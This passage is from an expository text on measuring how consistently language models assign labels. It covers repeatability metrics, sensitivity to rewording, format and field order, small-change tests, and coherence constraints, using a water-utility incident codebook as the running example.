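A simpler estimate, 5/6 to the fourth power, is 0.48. On average, this method overstates the chance of four correct runs in a row, while the formula gives the correct value. With only six runs, the score for any single record is still very coarse, so these measures are most useful when averaged over many records.

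For labeling, pass^k is more relevant than pass@k. A high pass@k helps someone who can recognize the right answer among several, but the water company can't check which label is right when it labels a new incident. Both measures also depend on whether the labels are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong label six times has perfect total agreement and a pass^4 of zero.

### Humanity's First Exam

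*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, applied these measures to tasks most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. The test has 136 families of four related prompts, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that 16 runs, four for each prompt, would all be correct.

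The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The table shows two of these models and two weaker ones.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

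For the top five models, average accuracy falls only from 96.9% on one try to 95.5% when four runs of the same prompt must all be right. Most of the drop to 85.8% comes from requiring success on four different prompts, not from repeating the same one. For nearly every prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra was either right on every run or wrong on every run, so its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they differ by 31 points. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to prompts that a model failed every time and half to prompts that it failed only sometimes.

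The scores probably understate how well these models handle ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. A family also tests more than rewording, since its prompts share a task but may rename the objects or change the picture so that the correct count is different. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. On families that used only text, which are closer to structured records, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on family pass^4.

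More reasoning made most models more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same pass@4 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, but its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings. In 2024, Atil and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which longer outputs were associated with less agreement. Their result is a correlation across tasks and models, and harder questions may produce both longer and less stable answers. Kelly and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of reasoning because they varied the reasoning setting while keeping the model and questions the same.

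### When the model changes

A user who asks for a model by name doesn't always get the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", and a provider can later point such a name at a different model. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because, by the time they ran the test, requests for it were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A labeling program that used the old name could have kept running with a different model. OpenAI also changes the configuration of its servers, which it says may happen a few times a year. It returns a code called a system fingerprint that lets users detect these changes.

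Recent results indicate how much a new model version can change the answers. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 85.7% of single tries and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 93.4%. At least 7.7% of the answers must therefore have gone from wrong to right, and more if any went from right to wrong. The gain from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol was only 1.2 points.

Repeatability can also change between versions of a model. Pinhanez and colleagues tested two versions of IBM's Granite 8B at temperature 0.3. Version 3.0 passed the nine-out-of-ten test on 52% of questions and version 3.1 passed it on 63%, although average accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.5%.

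These comparisons used openly numbered versions and test questions, so they do not show how many labels would change on ordinary records after an unannounced update. But even a modest change could mislead someone who tracks labels over time. Suppose the water company labels incidents as they arrive, and in June the provider switches to a model that applies "prolonged" more broadly. The share labeled harmful will rise even if the incidents are no different. Sending each record twice in a row would not reveal the problem, because the same model would answer both times. The company could avoid the switch by running its own copy of an open model, though new chips or software could still change the rounding.

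## Rewording or reformatting the question

Even if a model always gives the same label to the same text, the text will vary. One engineer enters a duration in hours and another in minutes, and a new analyst may rewrite the prompt. Wording invariance requires each label to have the same probability under both versions of a text, but only if the two versions mean the same thing.

Someone has to judge, without looking at the model's answers, whether two versions of a question mean the same thing, because if a different label counted as proof of a different meaning, no model could fail the consistency test.

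### When two versions mean the same

Two versions of a request are equivalent if the codebook supports the same labels under both for every possible record. The table applies this definition to five changes to the pump request.

| Change | Equivalent? |
|---|---|
| Put the duration before the sector | Yes, unless an instruction refers to a position, such as "the first field" |
| Send a table instead of JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with its value | Yes, if every value keeps its name and unit |
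| Rename the severity labels A, B and C | Yes, if each letter keeps its definition |
| List "serious" first instead of last | Yes |
| In the harm rule, replace "cut off an essential service" with "disrupted an essential service" | No |

The last change is easy to miss because both wordings support the same labels for the pump failure, which cut off the water and so also disrupted the service. The wordings differ for an incident that halves the water pressure for three days, since this disrupts the service without cutting it off. An analyst who tried both versions only on complete outages would see no labels flip and could wrongly conclude that the rewrite kept the question's meaning. Across all incidents, more would count as harmful under the new wording, and the model would be right to label them that way.

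Renaming labels is riskier when the new names are ordinary words. The written rule doesn't define "widespread", so a model may set its threshold for "serious" partly by what "serious" usually means. Changing the label to "critical" could then raise the threshold even if the rule stays the same.

Published tests also contain rewordings that change the question's meaning. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, treats several versions of a fact-checking prompt as equivalent. The standard version defines "pants on fire" as the label for inaccurate statements that make "a ridiculous claim", while one of the rewrites defines it as the label for statements that are "completely false and highly misleading". The claim that the moon is made of cheese fits the first definition but not the second, because it is ridiculous but misleads hardly anyone.

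A high similarity score doesn't show that two texts mean the same thing. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high score. They instead used entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. To establish that two texts have the same meaning, the check has to run in both directions, because "the incident injured two people" implies "the incident injured someone" but not the reverse.

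Alkaeed and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to reword each of 200 medical exam questions in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the two-way entailment check on at least two of three models, and 1,761 remained after review by two language models and a clinician.

### Field order and table format

In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) ran a test much like the incident example. They asked seven models to label records with named fields, choosing from a fixed list, and then repeated the requests in altered forms that kept all the information. Three of the models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The researchers also re-sent the original requests unchanged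 to see how many labels would differ anyway.

The original requests gave each record as a bare list of values, with a separate description of the fields. Writing the record as labeled lines, sentences, JSON or a table changed 12% to 21% of the labels, depending on the model and the format. For the openly available models, that was about ten times the rate for re-sending the same request. Shuffling or reversing the fields changed 15% to 23% of the labels. The next table shows how many answers changed under at least one such rewrite.

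| Model | Type | Classifying a record (6 rewrites) | Checking a claim about a table (10 rewrites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | decision | 34% | 19% |
| Clef | decision | 32% | 23% |
| Kev-27B | decision | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | language | 43% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | language | 32% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | language | 36% | 34% |

GPT-6 Luna ran at temperature 1, so its figures include ordinary random variation. The label changes had little effect on overall scores, because about as many labels went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Classification scores moved by less than a point for some models and by up to seven points for others.

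Results on the classification task probably overstate how inconsistent a model would be when applying a codebook. One of the task's datasets describes blood donors, and the model has to predict an outcome that the fields do not fully determine, so many cases are borderline. Checking a claim against a table is closer to applying a written rule. On that task, a single change of format or order altered 3% to 13% of the answers from models other than GPT-6 Luna.

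Some decision models were more sensitive than others to changes in the list of options. Renaming or reordering the options changed 2% to 8% of the classifications by Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, compared with 14% to 30% for Qwen and Llama. Clef is stable partly because software sorts the options before the model reads them. GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same answer to identical requests, but reversing the options changed 23% of its classifications. At least 92% of those changes were to the option now listed first. With a model like that, the water company could increase the number of incidents classified as serious just by listing "serious" first.

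Layout can matter because a model receives a table as one long sequence of tokens. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, asked three models to find the row containing a given value in a 256-cell table and return another value from that row. Writing the table row by row keeps each row together but separates most values from their column names, so the model has to work out the column from the position. Writing it column by column keeps the names beside the values but breaks up the rows.

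For tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the row-by-row layout was more accurate by 42 to 54 percentage points. For tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, the column-by-column layout was more accurate by 35 to 59 points. The layout should matter little for a single record with five fields. But if the company writes out 64 incidents column by column, the model may read the number of injuries from the wrong incident.

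The best format also depends on the model. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, had five models identify the medications of 200 invented patients from records in four formats. Mistral 7B's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included medications, was up to 19 points higher with a prose narrative than with raw JSON. Llama 3.3 70B did best with JSON, where its score was almost perfect.

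Even the names of the fields can affect a model's answers. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict a number from ten numeric fields. Renaming the fields from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed the average error by as much as 82%. These were numeric predictions by a 2024 model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a label would change.

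Early results showed larger effects from formatting. In a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which Liu cites, accuracy ranged from 4% to 80% depending on details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and found that overall scores changed far less, although many individual labels still changed.

### Paraphrased questions

Prompt stability scoring automates tests of rewording. A program paraphrases the prompt more and more freely, and the researcher calculates alpha at each step. If alpha drops below 0.8, Barrie and colleagues, who developed the method, advise checking whether the new prompt still means the same thing. If it does, the labeling method is fragile.

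Other early studies found that stability depended on the topic and on what the researchers measured. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes how Moore and colleagues asked models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. Large models were fairly consistent, sometimes more so than people, but less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded the questions in six standard tests. The scores of 34 models fell, but their ranking hardly changed.

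Average scores can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, for example by reordering clauses or adopting a formal tone. Each paraphrase had to differ enough from the original in wording and pass both a check by GPT-4.1-mini and a two-way entailment test. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the check.

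Faghih and colleagues scored each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across versions of the question. For Qwen3 1.7B, the two results differed on 23% of questions in TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. The gains and losses canceled out, so the model was right 16.9% of the time by either measure. For GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, the results differed on 3% of school mathematics problems and 14% of obscure factual questions. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more stable.

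Some of the remaining flips may come from faulty paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge for the school problems, agreement with the human annotators rose from 92% to about 98%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while the weakest models' rates barely changed. They conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the checks are. That seems right for the weaker models, but a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared for the two GPT-4.1 models, so paraphrase quality matters more when testing wording invariance in better models.

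Alkaeed and colleagues removed random variation from their clinical study by running 16 small open models on their own computers and reading each answer from the probabilities of the five option letters. Models changed their answer on 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the model was right. The 15% figure came from a model that answered only 29% of those questions correctly, so it had few correct answers that a rewording could make wrong.

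Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language caused some of the most flips. Changing abbreviations and switching from active to passive voice caused fewer. Extra medical training did not reliably reduce flips. The researchers had compressed the models to save memory, which sometimes made them less stable. Llama 3.1 8B changed 7% of its answers on one set of questions when compressed and 3% at full precision. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about the best current systems.

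Liu reworded the instructions but kept the items the same, which is closer to what happens when two analysts write prompts for the same codebook. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B each labeled two datasets with 20 prompts per dataset, ten formal and ten conversational. Liu measured inter-prompt reliability, which combines the share of items that get the same label under two prompts, averaged over all pairs of prompts, with how much that share varies between pairs.

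The interpretive task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they require, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini gave a question the same label under two different prompts about 71% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 81% with a prompt that began "Examine the meaning of the question" and 55% with one that began "If someone asks the following question". Llama's accuracy ranged from 39% to 76% across prompts.

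In the factual task, models rated 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Their answers looked far more stable than on the interpretive task when scored with partial credit for near misses, and Liu suggests that knowledge from training anchors them. On an evenly spaced six-step scale, two prompts that disagree by one step still score 0.8. When Liu counted only identical labels, agreement between prompts was just 46% to 71%, no better than on the interpretive task. Agreement varied less from one pair of prompts to another, but only in the sense that most pairs disagreed to a similar degree. Rewording therefore often changed the label on a factual statement but rarely moved the rating far.

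### Twelve ways to label the same tweets

An analyst can also leave the definitions alone and change how the program asks for the labels. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for two indicators, offensive language and hate speech. They varied three parts of the task design:

- The labels came from separate calls, from one call that asked about offensive language first, or from one call that asked about hate speech first.
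- Each call contained one tweet or six.
- The model gave only labels, or also stated its confidence in each label as a percentage.

These choices make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs. Each model labeled every tweet three times with each design, at temperature 1, for a total of about 756,000 labels per indicator.

The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between two designs, and 0.54 between a model and the majority of human coders. Random variation can't explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, because the comparison between designs used the most common label from three runs, which removes some of the randomness. Even for GPT-5.4, one of the most stable models, the usual label changed for about 14% of tweets in at least one design.

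The changes also affected the total share of tweets counted as hate speech, which ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% for the same tweets, depending on the model and design. Averaged over designs, the share was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

To find the sources of this spread, Reiter and colleagues calculated the prevalence of each label for every combination of model, design and run, which gave 252 estimates per indicator. They treated each estimate as a sum:

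prevalence = overall average + model + design + model-design interaction + run

The interaction term covers cases where a design affects one model differently from the others. The researchers count it as part of the effect of task design, because anyone who chooses a design gets both its overall effect and its interaction with the model. They also included sampling error, the uncertainty from using 3,000 tweets rather than all tweets. The design effect, a measure from survey statistics, is the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. In the table, it grows as each source of variance is added.

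| Source added | Standard deviation, offensive language | Standard deviation, hate speech | Design effect so far, offensive language | Design effect so far, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.75 points | 0.86 points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Run | 0.36 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 | 57.7 | 45.5 |
| Model | 3.25 | 6.93 | 76.7 | 110.6 |

Variances are squared standard deviations, and independent variances add up. For hate speech, the final design effect is therefore:

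(0.86² + 0.38² + 5.72² + 6.93²) / 0.86² ≈ 110

The small difference from 110.6 is due to rounding. The 95% margin of error for hate speech grows from ±1.7 percentage points to ±17.7.

The design effects of 76.7 and 110.6 include variation from the choice of model, so for a researcher who has already chosen one, the relevant figures are 57.7 and 45.5. They also depend on the number of tweets, because a larger sample shrinks only the sampling error. With the same models and designs, the hate-speech figure would be about 12 for 300 tweets and about 1,100 for 30,000. The standard deviations are easier to compare with other studies. The two indicators are unusually subjective, so labels that depend on clearer facts may vary less.

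Putting six tweets in one call raised the share labeled as hate speech in three models (by 11 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B) and lowered it in the other four (by 4 points in Llama 3.1 70B). A correction for prompt design that fits one model could therefore make another's estimate worse.

People are also sensitive to task design. Reiter and colleagues reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the labeling task. None of those versions asked for confidence, so the fairest comparison is with the six model designs that also didn't. For offensive language, the standard deviation between versions was 3.3 points for people and 4.6 for models. For hate speech, it was 2.7 for people and 5.1 for models. The models were thus 1.4 and 1.9 times as sensitive, though the comparison is rough because people and models did not get the same versions. Tests on people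 would also have predicted the models' responses poorly, since asking about both indicators together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points but raised the models' share by almost 3.

### Confidence as a warning sign

Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace testing other versions of the question to find which labels would change. Asking models for their confidence changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points on average. The stated confidence also depended on how the tweets were presented. Average confidence in the offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 points when the same tweets came in groups of six.

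Their data are more encouraging about individual tweets. Stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement with another design by only 5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual person. When the researchers compared tweets whose labels changed between designs with tweets whose labels didn't, the changed tweet had lower confidence 93% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 68% for the weakest model, against 50% expected by chance. Low confidence could therefore help an analyst choose which labels to recheck, but not predict how far the total would move under another design.

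In tests by Zhang and colleagues, stated confidence was a much worse guide to which labels would stay the same. They looked at the quarter of record classifications in which each model was most confident. For the four decision models, which return probabilities directly, 1% to 3% of these labels changed under any rewrite of the record. When Qwen3.8-27B stated its confidence, 23% of its most confident labels changed. The figure was 2.6% when the researchers instead measured its confidence by asking it the same question ten times.

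## Records that differ only slightly

Rewording a record doesn't change its facts, but records can also differ slightly in the facts themselves. No useful labeling scheme can give the same label to every pair of records that differ in this way.

Suppose a series of records describes two-day water outages in which nobody was injured. The first outage affected one person, the second two people, and so on up to a million. Two days is prolonged on any sensible reading, so every outage caused harm. The first is minor, and the last is serious because it was clearly widespread. If each record had the same label as its neighbor, all of them would be labeled "minor", including the last. At least one pair of neighboring records must therefore have different labels, although their outages differ by only one person.

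A label has to change somewhere, but a user can still make demands of the boundary:

- It should stay put. If a model switches to "serious" at 9,000 people for unit 3 and at 14,000 for unit 4, the label of a 10,000-person outage depends on the unit number.
- The labels should cross it only once. As the number of people rises, "minor" may become "serious" but should not change back.
- It should lie where the codebook puts it. For reportable incidents without serious harm, that is just above 24 hours. "Widespread" has no such figure, so the company would have to add one, say 10,000 people, before anyone could call a boundary misplaced.

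If the codebook sets the threshold at 10,000 people, a model that always switched labels at 12,000 would be consistent but would mislabel outages that affected 10,000 to 11,999 people.

### Labels that change back

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, studied what they call glitches, where a label changes and then changes back as one field rises within a narrow range and the others stay fixed. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

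Looking for glitches, rather than counting every nearby change of label, avoids many false alarms. A standard tool searched near 2,200 test records and found 258 places where a small edit changed one model's label. In 35 of them, neighboring training examples also had different labels, so a boundary there was expected. In 137, the neighboring examples all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few neighboring examples to tell.

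The team found glitches in almost every published model it examined. It also trained its own model on a public dataset to predict breast cancer. As a measure of cell deformity increased, the model's estimate of the likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again, which three oncologists confirmed made no medical sense. All of the models, including the team's own, were decision-tree models, which sort records through a series of numerical cut-offs and are especially prone to sudden jumps.

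Language models can also fail at isolated values. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 programming problems with blanks for the numbers in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. One problem asks for a function that adds up the even integers between two positions in a list. Changing the positions hardly changes the difficulty, yet each of the 22 models tested solved some versions of a problem and failed others. The models were writing code, not assigning labels, and the strongest were from the GPT-4o generation, so the study does not show how often current models would mislabel a record because of one number.

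### A distance between records

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) replaced the rule that similar cases get the same outcome with a limit on how much the outcome's probabilities may differ:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two records, and M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible labels for x. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's two probabilities, which also determines whether a label with a narrow lead remains the most probable. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the records are for the purpose at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one.

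In the pump incident, the unit number is irrelevant, so changing it adds no distance and the probabilities must stay the same. If each additional affected person adds 0.0001 to the distance, the probabilities may change by at most a hundredth of a percentage point per person. Going from certainly "minor" to certainly "serious" is a change of 100 percentage points, so it would take at least 10,000 more people.

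The condition has to apply to probabilities because it would be useless for fixed labels. If a system always gives a record the same label, D is either 0 or 1, so any two records less than 1 apart would need the same label. All the outages in the chain would then again get the same label. With probabilities, the chance of each label can change gradually along the chain.

A user can't have both a gradual transition and repeatable labels for the same records. Halfway up the slope, a record is labeled "serious" in half of all runs, so two runs disagree half the time. Greedy decoding would make the label repeatable but would bring back the sudden change at the point where "serious" becomes the most probable label.

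Half the sum of the changes can also hide large relative changes in the probability of rare labels. If the probability of "serious" rises from 1% to 2%, the measure counts this the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first rise doubles the probability. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative based on the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which gives 0.69 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

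The condition does not specify where the distance d comes from, and "Fairness Through Awareness" calls justifying it one of the most challenging parts of the framework. The paper suggests that a regulator might set the distance, that it should be public and open to revision, and that experts could judge sample pairs, which a program would use to estimate the distances between other pairs. Credit scores already work as a rough distance between borrowers.

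In the incident example, each indicator needs its own distance. Outages of 24 hours and of 24 hours and a minute are practically the same for severity. For the reportable indicator, their distance must be 1, or the condition would rule out the codebook's cut-off. The first injury can change severity completely, although a second makes no difference to it. Choosing d therefore mostly means deciding which differences matter, and that will be hard wherever the codebook is vague.

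Even with a perfect distance measure, a system can satisfy the condition and still label records badly. For example, a system that gives every record the same probabilities always satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the system with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the condition.

### Tests that need no reference label

Software testers can use such relations without a full distance. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, checks how a program's output responds to a change in its input. The tester needs to know only how the two outputs should be related, not what the correct output is. One such relation can be used to check any number of automatically generated cases, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected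 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), applies the idea to programs that process language. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test checks one skill with a simple case. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the label the same, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the label in a specified way. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

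The incident codebook supports one invariance test and two directional ones:

| Test | Change to the pump record | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant field | Unit 3 becomes unit 4 | All four labels stay the same |
| Decisive field | With the duration set to 5 minutes, injuries rise from 0 to 1 | Harm flips from "no" to "yes", severity from "none" to "serious" |
| Worsened field | People affected rise from 1,200 to 12,000 | Severity does not fall |

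The original incident may already count as serious, in which case adding an injury should not change its label. The second test therefore uses a five-minute outage, which is not prolonged under any interpretation, so the presence or absence of an injury determines both labels.

The third test is a *monotonicity rule*. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) states the general rule that if two cases differ only in a feature that counts in favor of an outcome, the case with more of that feature should not do worse. The test works even though the codebook never defines "widespread", because no definition could cover 1,200 people but not 12,000 in otherwise identical incidents. The rule does not apply to every field. High and low water pressure can both cause harm, for example, so severity could properly fall and then rise as the pressure increases.

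Only the decisive-field test detects a system whose labels don't depend on the record, because a program that gives every incident the same four labels passes the other two tests.

As with rewording, a tester has to compare the probability of each label rather than single answers, because at temperature 1, the second of two runs on the unchanged pump record gives a less severe label than the first about a quarter of the time.

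A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which label to correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that judges the sentiment of a sentence and changes its answer when a synonym replaces one word. The tester has found a likely fault without checking whether either answer is correct.

### A famous backer

Names are an obvious choice for the irrelevant-field test. Camuffo and colleagues asked a language model which of two clothing businesses was more likely to succeed, adding a sentence that said Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed the business model. Thiel and Musk are famous investors and entrepreneurs, while Kazemi, one of the study's authors, served as the unknown name. Over 20 draws per version, Thiel's name shifted the result by 12.7 percentage points compared with Kazemi's, and Musk's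 by 13.2.

A shift of 13 points changes which answer is more probable only if the leading answer was ahead by less than about 26 points, so many labels would stay the same. All the draws also concerned the same two businesses, so the experiment shows that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

It is also debatable whether the name was irrelevant. Camuffo and colleagues treat the shift as contamination by prestige, but the question was which business would succeed, and an investor could reasonably expect a billionaire's support to help. If the question had been only about the plan's quality, the same shift would have been a clear failure. The water company's codebook is easier to apply here because none of its rules mentions who operates the pump.

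Under the study's protocol, researchers should remove names that are irrelevant to what they are measuring and compare the labels assigned with and without them. Deleting one field may not be enough because, as Dwork and colleagues warn, other fields can encode the same information. For example, a distinctive system name might reveal the company that runs it.

The rest of the protocol deals with other sources of variation. For a single label, it calls for at least three equivalent prompts and ten draws from each, or 30 calls per record. The recommended version uses three to five prompts, 20 draws from each and two model families, or 120 to 200 calls. The protocol combines the results by majority vote and sends close votes to human reviewers. The prompt should give the model a neutral role, because asking for an environmental activist's view instead of an investor's moved the answer by 69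 points.

Researchers detect changes over time by keeping a fixed audit set of about 100 records (60% clear, 30% near a boundary and 10% unusual) and relabeling it whenever the model or its settings change. They continue if kappa changes by less than 0.05 and stop if it changes by 0.10 or more.

Those limits look too tight for small samples. The protocol accepts 30 to 50 records for a yes-or-no label, but with 40 records and two equally common labels, one new disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.05. Records near a boundary are also more likely to change label by chance. A researcher would first need to measure how much kappa varies when the same model labels the audit set twice.

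### A reversed criterion

Models can also fail to react to a change that should matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, judges whether an answer to a medical question satisfies a written criterion. The answers came from two other models, Gemma and Llama. The test used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by clinicians, and another model reversed the meaning of one criterion in each. Because the answer stayed the same, the verdict should have flipped.

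| Verdicts before and after the reversal | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In most of the failures, the judge found that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite. Some of these verdicts may be right. For example, an answer that mentioned no dose would violate both "states the correct dose" and its reversal, "states an incorrect dose". The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but reversing a criterion's meaning does not guarantee that every answer satisfies exactly one version.

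Even so, the flips give no evidence that the judge was applying the criterion to the answer. For Gemma's answers, the judge gave the verdict "satisfied" 5% of the time with one version of the criteria and 13% with the other. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on 17.0% of the answers, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation gives 32.7% for Llama's answers.

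A companion experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer, which is closer to editing a record. For each criterion, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge distinguished the two answers correctly in 37.7%, reversed them in 17.8% and gave both the same verdict in the rest. A judge that ignored the answers would produce correct and reversed verdicts equally often, so this judge responded to the answers, but weakly.

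The judge's verdicts seem to have depended heavily on the wording of the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two verdicts, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this predictability is legitimate, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. The judge was also a small model run at temperature 1, so the results don't show how a current model would perform, but they are a reason to run decisive-field tests on one.

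### Sensitivity and consistency within a class

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures that help locate records where a codebook or prompt is unclear. Both start from the average probability p that each label receives across several rewordings of the prompt.

*Sensitivity* is the entropy of those averages, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by its largest possible value for C labels:

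sensitivity = −Σ p ln p / ln C

If the model labels a record "minor" under all 30 rewordings, the record's sensitivity is 0. If 20 rewordings give "minor" and 10 give "serious", it is 0.58, and an even split among all three severity labels gives 1. The calculation needs no reference labels.

*Consistency*, in their narrower sense, compares two records that have the same reference label:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p₁ − p₂|

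Suppose a second serious incident gets "minor" from 10 rewordings and "serious" from 20. Both records have a sensitivity of 0.58, but their probabilities differ by a third, so their consistency is 0.67. The measure resembles Dwork and colleagues' condition with the distance d set to 0 for any two records in the same class. Reference labels determine this distance only for records in the same class, and those records may have little in common besides their label.

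Neither measure is enough alone. A system that always gives the same label scores perfectly on both, and one that picks labels uniformly at random has a sensitivity and a consistency of 1. In tests of four models on five sets of texts, the two measures were almost unrelated once the researchers left out cases with very low sensitivity. When Llama 3 70B sorted scientific papers into seven classes, rewording rarely changed its labels (sensitivity 0.04), but papers from the same class often got different labels (consistency 0.48).

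High sensitivity can be a sign that the prompt is missing a rule. On a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity for Llama 3 all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The prompt had not made clear that the correct label was "Number". After Errica and colleagues added a sentence putting questions about dates in that class, average sensitivity on the ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21, and the share of correct answers across the 30 rewordings rose from 51% to 86%. Because these were the ten worst cases, the gain over all questions would be smaller.

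The water company could rank its incidents the same way before paying anyone to label them. If five-hour outages ranked highest, the codebook would probably need to replace "prolonged" with a number of hours.

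## Labels that must agree with one another

The labels given to one record are coherent if they obey the constraints that link the indicators. The tests so far instead compare labels from different queries.

### Kinds of constraint

Most constraints take one of five forms. Some of the examples below add an indicator to the incident codebook.

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Two labels never occur together | Harm "no" and severity "serious" |
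| Implication | One label requires another | A serious incident is reportable |
| Skip rule | A question gets "not applicable" exactly when its precondition fails | "Was the injury permanent?" is not applicable exactly when nobody was injured |
| Order | One label never ranks below another | Severity at the worst moment is at least as high as severity an hour later |
| Aggregation | An overall label follows from its parts | A storm is as severe as the worst incident it caused |

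An implication such as "every serious incident is reportable" constrains labels in only one direction, since a reportable incident need not be serious. A skip rule requires the model to skip a question when its precondition fails and to answer it when the precondition holds. A model that always answered "not applicable" would break the rule whenever the precondition held.

### Rules as edits

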